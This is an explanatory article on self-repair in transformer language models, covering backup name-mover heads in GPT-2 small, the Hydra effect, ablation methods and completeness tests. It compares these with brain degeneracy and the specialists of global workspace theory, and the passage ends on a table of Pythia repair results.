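# Backup heads and self-repair in transformers, compared with degeneracy in the brain

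## Attention heads, ablation and the specialists of global workspace theory

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can partly compensate for damage, a behavior called self-repair. When a researcher switches off one part of a trained model, parts later in the computation often change their output and make up for some of the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that a whole attention layer could increase its contribution after an earlier one was disabled.

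Self-repair in transformers resembles the way people and animals often keep or regain an ability after brain damage. Biologists use the term degeneracy when parts with different structures can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, presupposes that a mind contains many specialist processors, each with its own limited job. Attention heads are natural candidates for these specialists in a language model, but it is unclear whether self-repair strengthens or weakens the case for treating them that way.

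### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To do this, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. At first the vector encodes only the token and its position. A stack of layers then adds to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in all.

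An attention head selects earlier positions in the text and copies information from them to the current position. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small, more traditional neural network that transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as routing information between positions and MLPs as refining and enriching the information that arrives.

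Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the update at layer $l$ as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, $H$ is the number of heads, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP layer. Applying the formula layer after layer shows that the final vector equals the starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP layer at that position. This is what makes it possible to talk about one head's share of a prediction.

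The terms of the sum depend on one another. Each component computes its output from the residual stream as earlier components have left it, so deleting an early term changes the input to every later component. Heads in the same layer process the same input in parallel, as *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) points out, so a head cannot react to the loss of another head in its layer. Any reaction has to come from a later layer or, in models where the MLP follows attention, from the MLP in the same layer.

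After the last layer the model normalizes the final vector and converts it into logits, the scores for candidate next tokens. For the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, which has about 7 billion parameters and belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family, the step is

$$\text{logits} = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G\,W_U, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Here $z$ is the final residual stream, $d$ is the number of entries in it, $G$ holds a learned scaling factor for each entry, and $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, has one column per token. GPT-2 uses a closely related normalization. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, removing one term slightly rescales all the others. Researchers who want the contributions to add up exactly hold $\sigma$ at its value from the intact run.

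### What a head computes

Two things define a head's behavior on a given text: where it attends and what it copies. Wang and colleagues separate these into two matrices. The QK matrix compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and the comparisons yield attention weights that sum to one. The OV matrix fixes what the head writes once the weights are set. Leaving out normalization, the output at position $t$ is

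$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, r_s$$

with $A_{t,s}$ the weight on position $s$ and $r_s$ the residual stream there.

Suppose a head at the final "to" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" puts nearly all its attention weight on "Mary", and its OV matrix preserves the identity of names. The head then adds a vector at the final position that raises the logit of "Mary" as the next token. A different head might attend to the same word but copy other information about it, such as its place in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head can pass on information from only 64 of them at a time.

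Training sets these matrices, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The content of the residual stream varies from text to text, and the attention weights vary with it. So when later components respond to a missing head, they do so without any learning. The same matrices receive a different sum and return a different output, within a single pass through the layers.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

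Ablating a component means replacing its output while leaving the weights unchanged. McGrath and colleagues compare this to standard methods in neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. The intervention is much cleaner in a transformer, since the experimenter knows every connection and can read every value. But the experimenter still has to choose what to replace the output with, and the results can depend on that choice.

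Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. A head's output may be roughly the same on all texts, plus a smaller part that varies, and later components may have come to rely on the constant part during training. Zero ablation removes both parts, so later components receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice.

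They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so what it removes depends on which texts are in the set. Their test sentences all mention one name twice, like "John" above. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because this is true of all of them. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, grouped by template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

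Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produces on another text. Later components then receive a real output of that component, but from a different context. The results can be noisy because a single substitute text may push the prediction in a particular direction, so McGrath and colleagues drew substitutes from 15 other prompts. Individual substitutions had widely varying effects, but on average they brought the ablated layer's own contribution to the predicted token close to zero.

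### Direct and total effect

Researchers can use ablation to measure two effects of a component on a token's logit. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit, with all later components held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let the later ones react.

The direct effect needs no ablation at all. Since the final vector is a sum, one can take a head's output, divide it by the fixed $\sigma$, multiply it by $G W_U$ and read off the entry for the token in question. If a researcher then replaces the output $a$ with a substitute $\tilde a$, the direct effect changes by

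$$\frac{\tilde a - a}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U$$

at that entry. Only components at the final position have a direct effect on the next token. A head working at "Mary" can influence the prediction after "to" only if some later head carries its output across.

A made-up example shows how the two measurements relate. Four sources contribute to the logit of "Mary", the normalization scale is fixed at 1, and a researcher zero-ablates head A.

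| Source | Intact model | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later head B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit of "Mary" | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Ablating head A reduces its direct effect from 2.0 to zero, a change of −2.0. The outputs of later components could also change, but in this example they depend only on parts of the stream that head A does not affect, so they stay the same. The logit falls from 3.0 to 1.0, a total effect of −2.0. Self-repair, defined as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect, is −2.0 − (−2.0) = 0.

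If head B had responded by raising its contribution from 1.0 to 2.2, the logit would have fallen by only 0.8, and self-repair would have been 1.2. If head B had depended on head A and dropped to 0.4, the logit would have fallen by 2.6. Before they ran their experiments, McGrath and colleagues reasonably expected the second outcome. An ablation removes the component's own contribution and may break later components that need it, so the loss should be at least as large as the direct effect.

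Published studies apply these definitions differently. McGrath and colleagues track the logit of the model's top prediction after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary (only relative values matter, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged). Wang and colleagues track the difference between the logits of the two names. They also measure direct effects by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, and they count routes through later MLP layers as direct. They therefore include an MLP layer's reaction in the direct effect, while McGrath and colleagues include it in the compensation.

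### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed it into a theory about the brain. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers calls it perhaps the leading current theory of consciousness in cognitive neuroscience.

Baars started from a large population of specialist processors, each handling one kind of work, such as vision, hearing, memory or the control of movement. They run in parallel, and none of them is conscious. A workspace of small capacity connects them. The processors compete for access to it, and the winning content goes out to all the others, which can then use it. Consciousness handles little at a time, one thing after another. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) retells Baars's theater image, in which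 the specialists are an audience working in the dark and a content becomes conscious when it gets onto the small lit stage that everyone can see.

Dehaene and colleagues identified the workspace with a widely distributed network of neurons that originates in frontal and parietal areas of the cortex. On their account, a strong enough perceptual representation triggers "ignition", an abrupt change after which activity across the network encodes that content and feedback loops sustain it. Broadcast is therefore all-or-nothing. Some philosophers think this explains only access consciousness, meaning the availability of information for reasoning and report, and leaves open why broadcast should come with any experience, but the theory needs the specialists on either reading.

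In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned several theories of consciousness into a checklist of "indicator properties" for AI systems. Four of these come from global workspace theory. The first is "Multiple specialised systems capable of operating in parallel (modules)". The other three concern the workspace, which must have limited capacity, make its contents available to every module, and allow the system to call on modules in succession for complex tasks.

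The requirement of specialists is fairly undemanding. A module can be open to information from elsewhere in the system, and it does not need dedicated parts that were assigned a function before training. Butlin and colleagues allow that more independent and more differentiated modules might make a system a better candidate for consciousness, but they think the theory is mainly about the process that integrates the modules. A follow-up article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), again derives indicators from neuroscientific theories, and its abstract mentions no change to this one. In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (2024), Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues built an agent based on the checklist and trained it to navigate 3D environments by sight and sound. They made the first indicator stricter by adding "and independently from each other",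 and self-repair challenges this added condition far more than it challenges the original wording.

### Heads as candidate specialists

Attention heads seem like natural candidates for the specialists of global workspace theory. A model has many of them, those in a layer run in parallel, and researchers can describe what some of them do in a sentence. Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted 26 heads of GPT-2 small into seven classes by what each does for a single grammatical task. The heads' outputs go into a common stream that later components can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls that stream a "shared communication channel", which sounds much like a workspace.

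Still, few people have explicitly proposed attention heads as the specialists. One proposal appears in an unsigned reader's comment on Larissa Schiavo's newsletter, but the commenter doubts the idea almost at once, because the model adds up the heads' outputs rather than making them compete. Butlin and colleagues considered the residual stream as a possible workspace and rejected it. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, summarize the reason as a dilemma. If modules sit in particular layers, as heads do, the broadcast fails because nothing written in a late layer can reach an early one. If modules spread over many layers, nothing separates them from the stream. The first half of the dilemma counts against the residual stream as a workspace, but heads could still be specialists without a workspace.

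Self-repair also makes it harder to tell whether a head is specialized. Much of the evidence that a head has a particular job comes from ablating it and measuring what the model then does worse. If a later head takes over, the model does only a little worse, even though the first head was doing the job in the intact model. Neuroscientists describe brain regions as specialized even though brains also compensate for damage. If they are justified in doing so, it should also be justified to call a head a specialist when another head can take over its job, unless the compensation is of a different kind in the two cases.

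## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the first documented case of self-repair in a language model while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, not "John", its subject. They called this task indirect object identification.

The test sentences came from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference between the correct name and the other averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences and an average probability of 49%.

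GPT-2 small is less reliable at the task than one might think from the 99.3% figure. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted a prompt as solved only if the model's continuation began with the correct name. The model solved 79.7% of 300 prompts, and failed 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys". Part of the gap comes from the stricter measure, which requires the correct name to beat every other token, not only the other name. Still, the circuit described below explains the model's average behavior over fairly uniform sentences.

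### The algorithm and the circuit

Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This is a shortcut because it doesn't depend on who is giving what to whom. Wang and colleagues checked that the model relies on it by adding a sentence that mentions Mary a second time. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" in only 0.4% of cases.

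They traced the three steps to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together produce a behavior. The table lists the circuit's 26 heads by class. The label 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so the last layer is layer 11.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" to the next position, "went" |
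| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it is |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
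| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute much more once the name movers are gone |

The abstracts of the published conference version and a workshop version of Wang and colleagues' paper mention 28 heads, but the full text lists 26. The higher number is probably left over from an earlier count.

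The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, namely which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. When both were reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16, nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before. So the name movers do not work out the answer on their own. They copy the name that earlier heads have left as the best target for their attention, and any later head that can read the same information could in principle copy the same name.

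### How path patching found the name movers

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backward from the logits. They first used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. They recorded the outputs of all heads on the original sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Then, for one head at a time, they reran the original sentence, replaced that head's output with its output from the matching sentence, and held every other head at its original output.

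Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 in this way greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so these last two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. Because the procedure holds all other heads fixed, it could not show how they would change if the name movers were missing.

Further tests supported the idea that the first three heads copy names. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention from the final position to the indirect object. The more attention a head paid to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. To see what the heads would do with other names, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix, which simulates the head attending only to that name, and converted the result into logits. For all three heads, the original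 name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The two negative heads gave a similar result with the sign of the matrix reversed (98%, against 12% for an average head). They attend to names and lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues guessed that this keeps the model from being too confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

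*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads from their weights alone, without running the model. The results match these descriptions: all three name movers were identified as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them. The paper also found that each of the five heads implements many other relations between tokens, so "name mover" describes only what these heads do in one task.

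### The knockout

Most of the classes contain several heads that seem to do the same thing, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some name movers. To check, they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model.

They then repeated the path-patching search in the damaged model. Heads that had made small positive contributions before were now the main contributors. The researchers kept the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, and named them "Backup Name Mover Heads". They describe the cutoff as arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

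When they looked at what the eight heads do in the intact model, they found four kinds of behavior:

- Four heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble the name movers. They attend to the indirect object and copy it.
- Two heads (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both.
- One head (11.2) attends more to the first "John" and mostly raises the logit of "John", the wrong answer.
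- One head (9.7) attends to the second "John". The main text says that it copies the name, while the appendix says that it "writes negatively", which would lower the logit of "John" and so help the correct answer.

At most six of the eight backup heads can have changed their output in response to the knockout. The other two, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so they read the residual stream before any of the three name movers has added to it. The measured direct effect of 9.0 and 9.7 could still grow, because the measurement includes later MLP layers and the final normalization, both of which the knockout can affect. These two heads may also have been above the 2% cutoff from the start, since Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much it had grown.

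After the knockout, the negative heads also changed, lowering the logit difference by less than before. Head 10.7 even raised it slightly. Part of the compensation therefore came from this change rather than from other heads copying "Mary".

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *ObserverBench* (2026), a test of methods for predicting the results of interventions, uses the same three name movers, eight backup heads and two negative heads, and again finds backup behavior when whole groups are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues found that removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each separately.

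To test whether the backup heads' increased direct contribution helps preserve the model's performance, Gong and colleagues prevented the increase. They ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than with ablation alone, so the backup heads' response accounts for part of the compensation. This further drop was about half of the 1.11 increase in the heads' direct contribution, presumably because other components, such as the negative heads, adjusted in response.

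The response is also specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues ranked all remaining heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew once the name movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They then repeated the test, removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets, they used the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by their removal. The figure dropped to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. General damage to the model is therefore not enough to trigger this response in the eight backup heads.

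### Completeness

The backup heads exposed a weakness in the obvious way to test an explanation of a model, which is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the rest still does the task. Wang and colleagues call this criterion faithfulness. With only the circuit's 26 heads and the MLP layers active, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance.

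A circuit can pass this test even if it leaves out half the relevant components. Their example is a model with two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, whose outputs are combined with OR, so that either one is enough. Someone who has found only $C_1$ will see it do the task perfectly and may conclude that the explanation is complete.

The remedy is to damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and compare them again. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit and $K$ any set of components in $C$. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

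$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every choice of $K$. Suppose that either half of the OR model produces a logit difference of 3 on its own. Taking $K = C_1$ leaves the proposed circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the full model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. The incompleteness is 3, and the missing half has come to light.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit in GPT-2 small with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three less clear-cut early heads. The simpler circuit was more faithful, within 0.1 of the full model. But when they removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model did much better. An account of the intact model therefore loses little by leaving out the backup heads, but it doesn't correctly predict how the model behaves once the name movers are ablated.

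Testing every $K$ is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search, which added one component at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. Their circuit did well on the first two, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. On the greedy search, the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one.

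This failure is serious because, for some combinations of ablations, the circuit is almost no help in predicting what the model will do. The sets mix heads from several classes and have no obvious interpretation, so it is hard to tell which components are missing. Adding the backup heads fixed the one gap the researchers already knew about, but the greedy search suggests there are others of the same general kind.

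Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. The mismatch was 0.47 for the primary circuit and 0.30 for the full documented circuit. Adding the top eight heads from their own ranking to the primary circuit reduced the mismatch to 0.24, so the original list of eight backup heads is probably not the best account of which heads respond to the removal.

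### What "backup" claimed

In 2022, Wang and colleagues made the fairly strong claim that backup name-mover heads "do not normally move" the indirect object to the output and take on the role only if the regular name movers are knocked out. This suggests that the backup heads are otherwise idle. Wang and colleagues said the cause of this behavior was unclear and guessed that it was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. However, a comment on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* mentions backup heads in GPT-Neo, which another commenter describes as a model without dropout.

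Their own data already fit the claim loosely. Four of the eight heads attended to and copied the right name in the intact model, only more weakly. The 0.57 that Gong and colleagues measured before any ablation is similar evidence, since it is more than a fifth of the total logit difference on their sentences. They nevertheless call the heads "dormant", which seems too strong for the group as a whole.

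Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked beyond this one type of sentence and report that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated. They no longer regard the two groups as meaningfully different kinds of component. They also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same input, and that something written to the stream between them, most likely by the name movers, usually suppresses the backup heads. These results show that the backup heads don't sit idle until an ablation, but Rushing and Nanda do not say how often they move names on ordinary text, so it remains unclear whether name moving is a major part of what they do.

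In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu went further and argued that the heads do not switch roles at all. An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without a component, so it cannot distinguish a head that turns on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They instead varied the strength of a signal in small steps. The response of a head that turns on should stay flat up to some threshold and then rise, whereas a fixed response should follow a straight line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads in the circuit that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven contributed more to the correct answer as the signal got weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

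This is good evidence against a sudden handover, but most of it comes from a different task, in which four larger models judge statements true or false. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads also did not fit the pattern. The straight line doesn't fully support the name "counterweight", because a head with this kind of response may either oppose the correct answer in the intact model, as the negative heads do, or already support it a little and support it more when the name movers are removed. The second description matches heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 well, so "backup" is still a reasonable name for them if it means only that they contribute more when other heads contribute less.

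## How much self-repair there is, across layers, heads and models

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in one circuit of a small model, using a single type of sentence. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues measured compensation for whole attention layers in a larger model. A year later, Rushing and Nanda measured it for single heads in several models on ordinary text. In both studies, ablating a layer or head often changed the output much less than the loss of its direct effect alone would have, but the amount of compensation depended heavily on the layer, the head and the text.

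### Reading a self-repair score

Rushing and Nanda write the definition of self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the logit is that of the correct next token and DE stands for direct effect. They use resample ablation, with substitute outputs taken from unrelated text. Such an output usually does little for the token in question, so the head's direct effect drops to about zero, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is roughly minus the original direct effect.

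In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model made up for 60% of the loss. The table shows this example alongside some made-up cases.

| Direct effect before ablation | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
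| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that lowers the logit |

The last two rows have the same score but opposite meanings. If the head raised the token's logit, a negative score means that removing the head lowered the logit by more than the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head's output, and they leave it aside. If the head lowered the logit, removing the head should raise the logit by the same amount. A negative score then means that later components offset part of that rise, which is compensation.

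The score is also a net figure. Suppose that after the ablation, one later head adds 0.4 more than before, while another, which depended on the missing output, adds 0.4 less. The self-repair score is then zero, even though both heads' contributions changed.

### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues tested their Chinchilla-type model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They resample-ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, at the final position, and averaged the results over 15 substitute prompts.

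Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in late layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect, but ablating them does a lot of damage because later layers build on their output. At the end of the model, few later layers remain that could react, so the two measures largely agree. Some layers in between contribute a lot to the predicted token, but the model loses only a fraction of that contribution when they are ablated.

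To find out what makes up the difference, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In their illustrative examples, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They acknowledge that the myth is an imperfect match, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the logit still falls on average. Many MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it by less after the ablation.

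The researchers then added up all these reactions. If $k$ is the ablated attention layer, $L$ the last layer, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$, the compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m_l)$$

The second sum starts at layer $k$ itself because in this model the MLP comes after attention within each layer. The logit can change only through the components' direct effects, so this sum equals self-repair, apart from changes in the final normalization.

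For each layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the ablated layer's direct effect across all the prompts. The slope is the compensation per logit of lost direct effect. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 logits would cause a net loss of about 0.6 logits. The slope was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, so on average the compensation was incomplete.

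The fit also shows how closely the compensation tracks the loss from one prompt to the next. It was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, and even highly predictable compensation can make up for only part of the loss.

Layer 23 isn't a good example of heads taking over from other heads either, because almost all of the response there came from MLP layers that erased less of the top token's logit. Later attention layers made up a considerable part of the response when the researchers ablated early layers, but by layer 22 the MLP response was much more predictive. McGrath and colleagues still credit the 92% to the Hydra effect, which was their name for attention layers growing in importance when another is cut off. In that sense, the Hydra effect explains very little of the response at layer 23, where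 their evidence for compensation is clearest. The 70% figure also combines attention and MLP responses, so it doesn't measure how well heads can replace each other.

These results come from one model and one kind of prompt, and an attention layer contains many heads that may do unrelated things. McGrath and colleagues asked how much of the effect would appear across the full range of training text, and whether the same heads would respond in different contexts.

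### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text from The Pile, a large and varied collection also used to train Pythia, a family of open research models. They tested several Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. The Pythia and GPT-2 tests generally covered one million tokens, and the tests on larger models covered fewer.

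They ablated one head at a time and measured the logit of the actual next token. McGrath and colleagues instead measured the logit of the model's top prediction, whether or not it was right.

For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head lowered the logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. The MLP in the last layer can't compensate for a missing head either, because the attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer both work from the same input, so only the final normalization can offset the removal. A self-repair score can therefore be positive even when no other component has taken over any of the head's work.

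Most heads matter on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects cases with little to repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore compared models on only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, about 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of all these models.

This selection is useful for studying the loss of a head when it contributes most, but it doesn't give a typical amount of self-repair. It may also favor compensation from normalization. Rushing and Nanda point out that when one head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, which makes normalization's contribution larger.

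Self-repair was usually partial, and ablating a head still made the model slightly but noticeably worse on average. The amount of self-repair varied widely between heads, even within a layer. It also varied between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda showed this by plotting 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, later parts of the model compensated on average, but individual tokens varied widely. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, there was no clear relation between the head's contribution to a token and how much worse the model did without it.

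Head 20.14 is the more interesting of these two because it often has a large direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate almost completely for its loss. They had suspected that the poor correlation in the earlier study came from the drastic step of ablating entire layers, and that smaller ablations might give cleaner results, but the single-head data were just as noisy.

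On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. If a backup simply took over the head's job, the logit should return to roughly its old value. The increase suggests that at least some of the compensation comes from something other than substitution.

Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule describes how much self-repair occurs, and they give "70% repair for all late-layer heads" as an example of a claim that their data contradict. They had trouble computing a meaningful average percentage because a few tokens on which a head has little direct effect can dominate it. If the direct effect is 0.01 and self-repair is 0.2, for example, the model has "repaired" 2,000% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda therefore plot self-repair in logits and don't give a single figure for how much of a head's contribution survives. The 70%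 that McGrath and colleagues found is best read as a result about certain layers of one model on factual prompts.

### Heads without visible self-repair

Previous-token heads and induction heads are possible exceptions to self-repair. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it, and induction heads use this to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Rushing and Nanda remark that models don't seem to repair the loss of either type, but they call this anecdotal and report no measurements. They guess that models need these basic operations on all texts and so have dedicated heads for them.

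The remark is also hard to interpret because the formula measures only the repair of direct effects. A previous-token head mainly supplies information to later heads, so it may have little direct effect to repair. If it is removed, the later heads lose their input and the score is likely to be negative. Another head might restore part of that input, but this would only make the score somewhat less negative. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that focusing on direct effects is a strong limitation.

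Gong and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on direct effects. As in their test of the backup name movers, they removed a group of heads, fixed another head's output at its value in the intact model, and checked whether performance fell further. They tested name movers and S-inhibition heads on the name task, and induction and duplicate-token heads on repeated sequences.

One study tested whether its ranking of likely backups predicted which heads compensated. The ranking and the measured compensation agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly, with an average rank agreement of 0.12. The study also looked in eight models outside the GPT-2 family for induction heads that became more important once the main induction heads were removed. In all eight, adding these heads to an incomplete circuit improved it more than adding the same number of random heads.

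This is some evidence that models can partly compensate for missing induction heads, although it doesn't show how much. An anecdote is not enough evidence to treat induction heads as irreplaceable. Whether models can compensate for missing previous-token heads is still an open question, since Gong and colleagues did not remove them as a group.

### Larger and newer models

Both main studies predate most language models now in use, and replications in larger or newer models seem to be scarce. The closest is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which reused the name task to compare six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits this comparison because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order.

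Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated groups of heads that retrieve the correct name, and measured the logit difference between the two names. They apply the formula above to each group, defining repair as the lost direct effect minus the fall in the logit difference. The ten strongest heads contribute 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model, so they adjusted the ablation to remove about 0.8 logits of direct effect from every model, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives averages over 2,000 prompts, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

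| Pythia model | Lost direct effect | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

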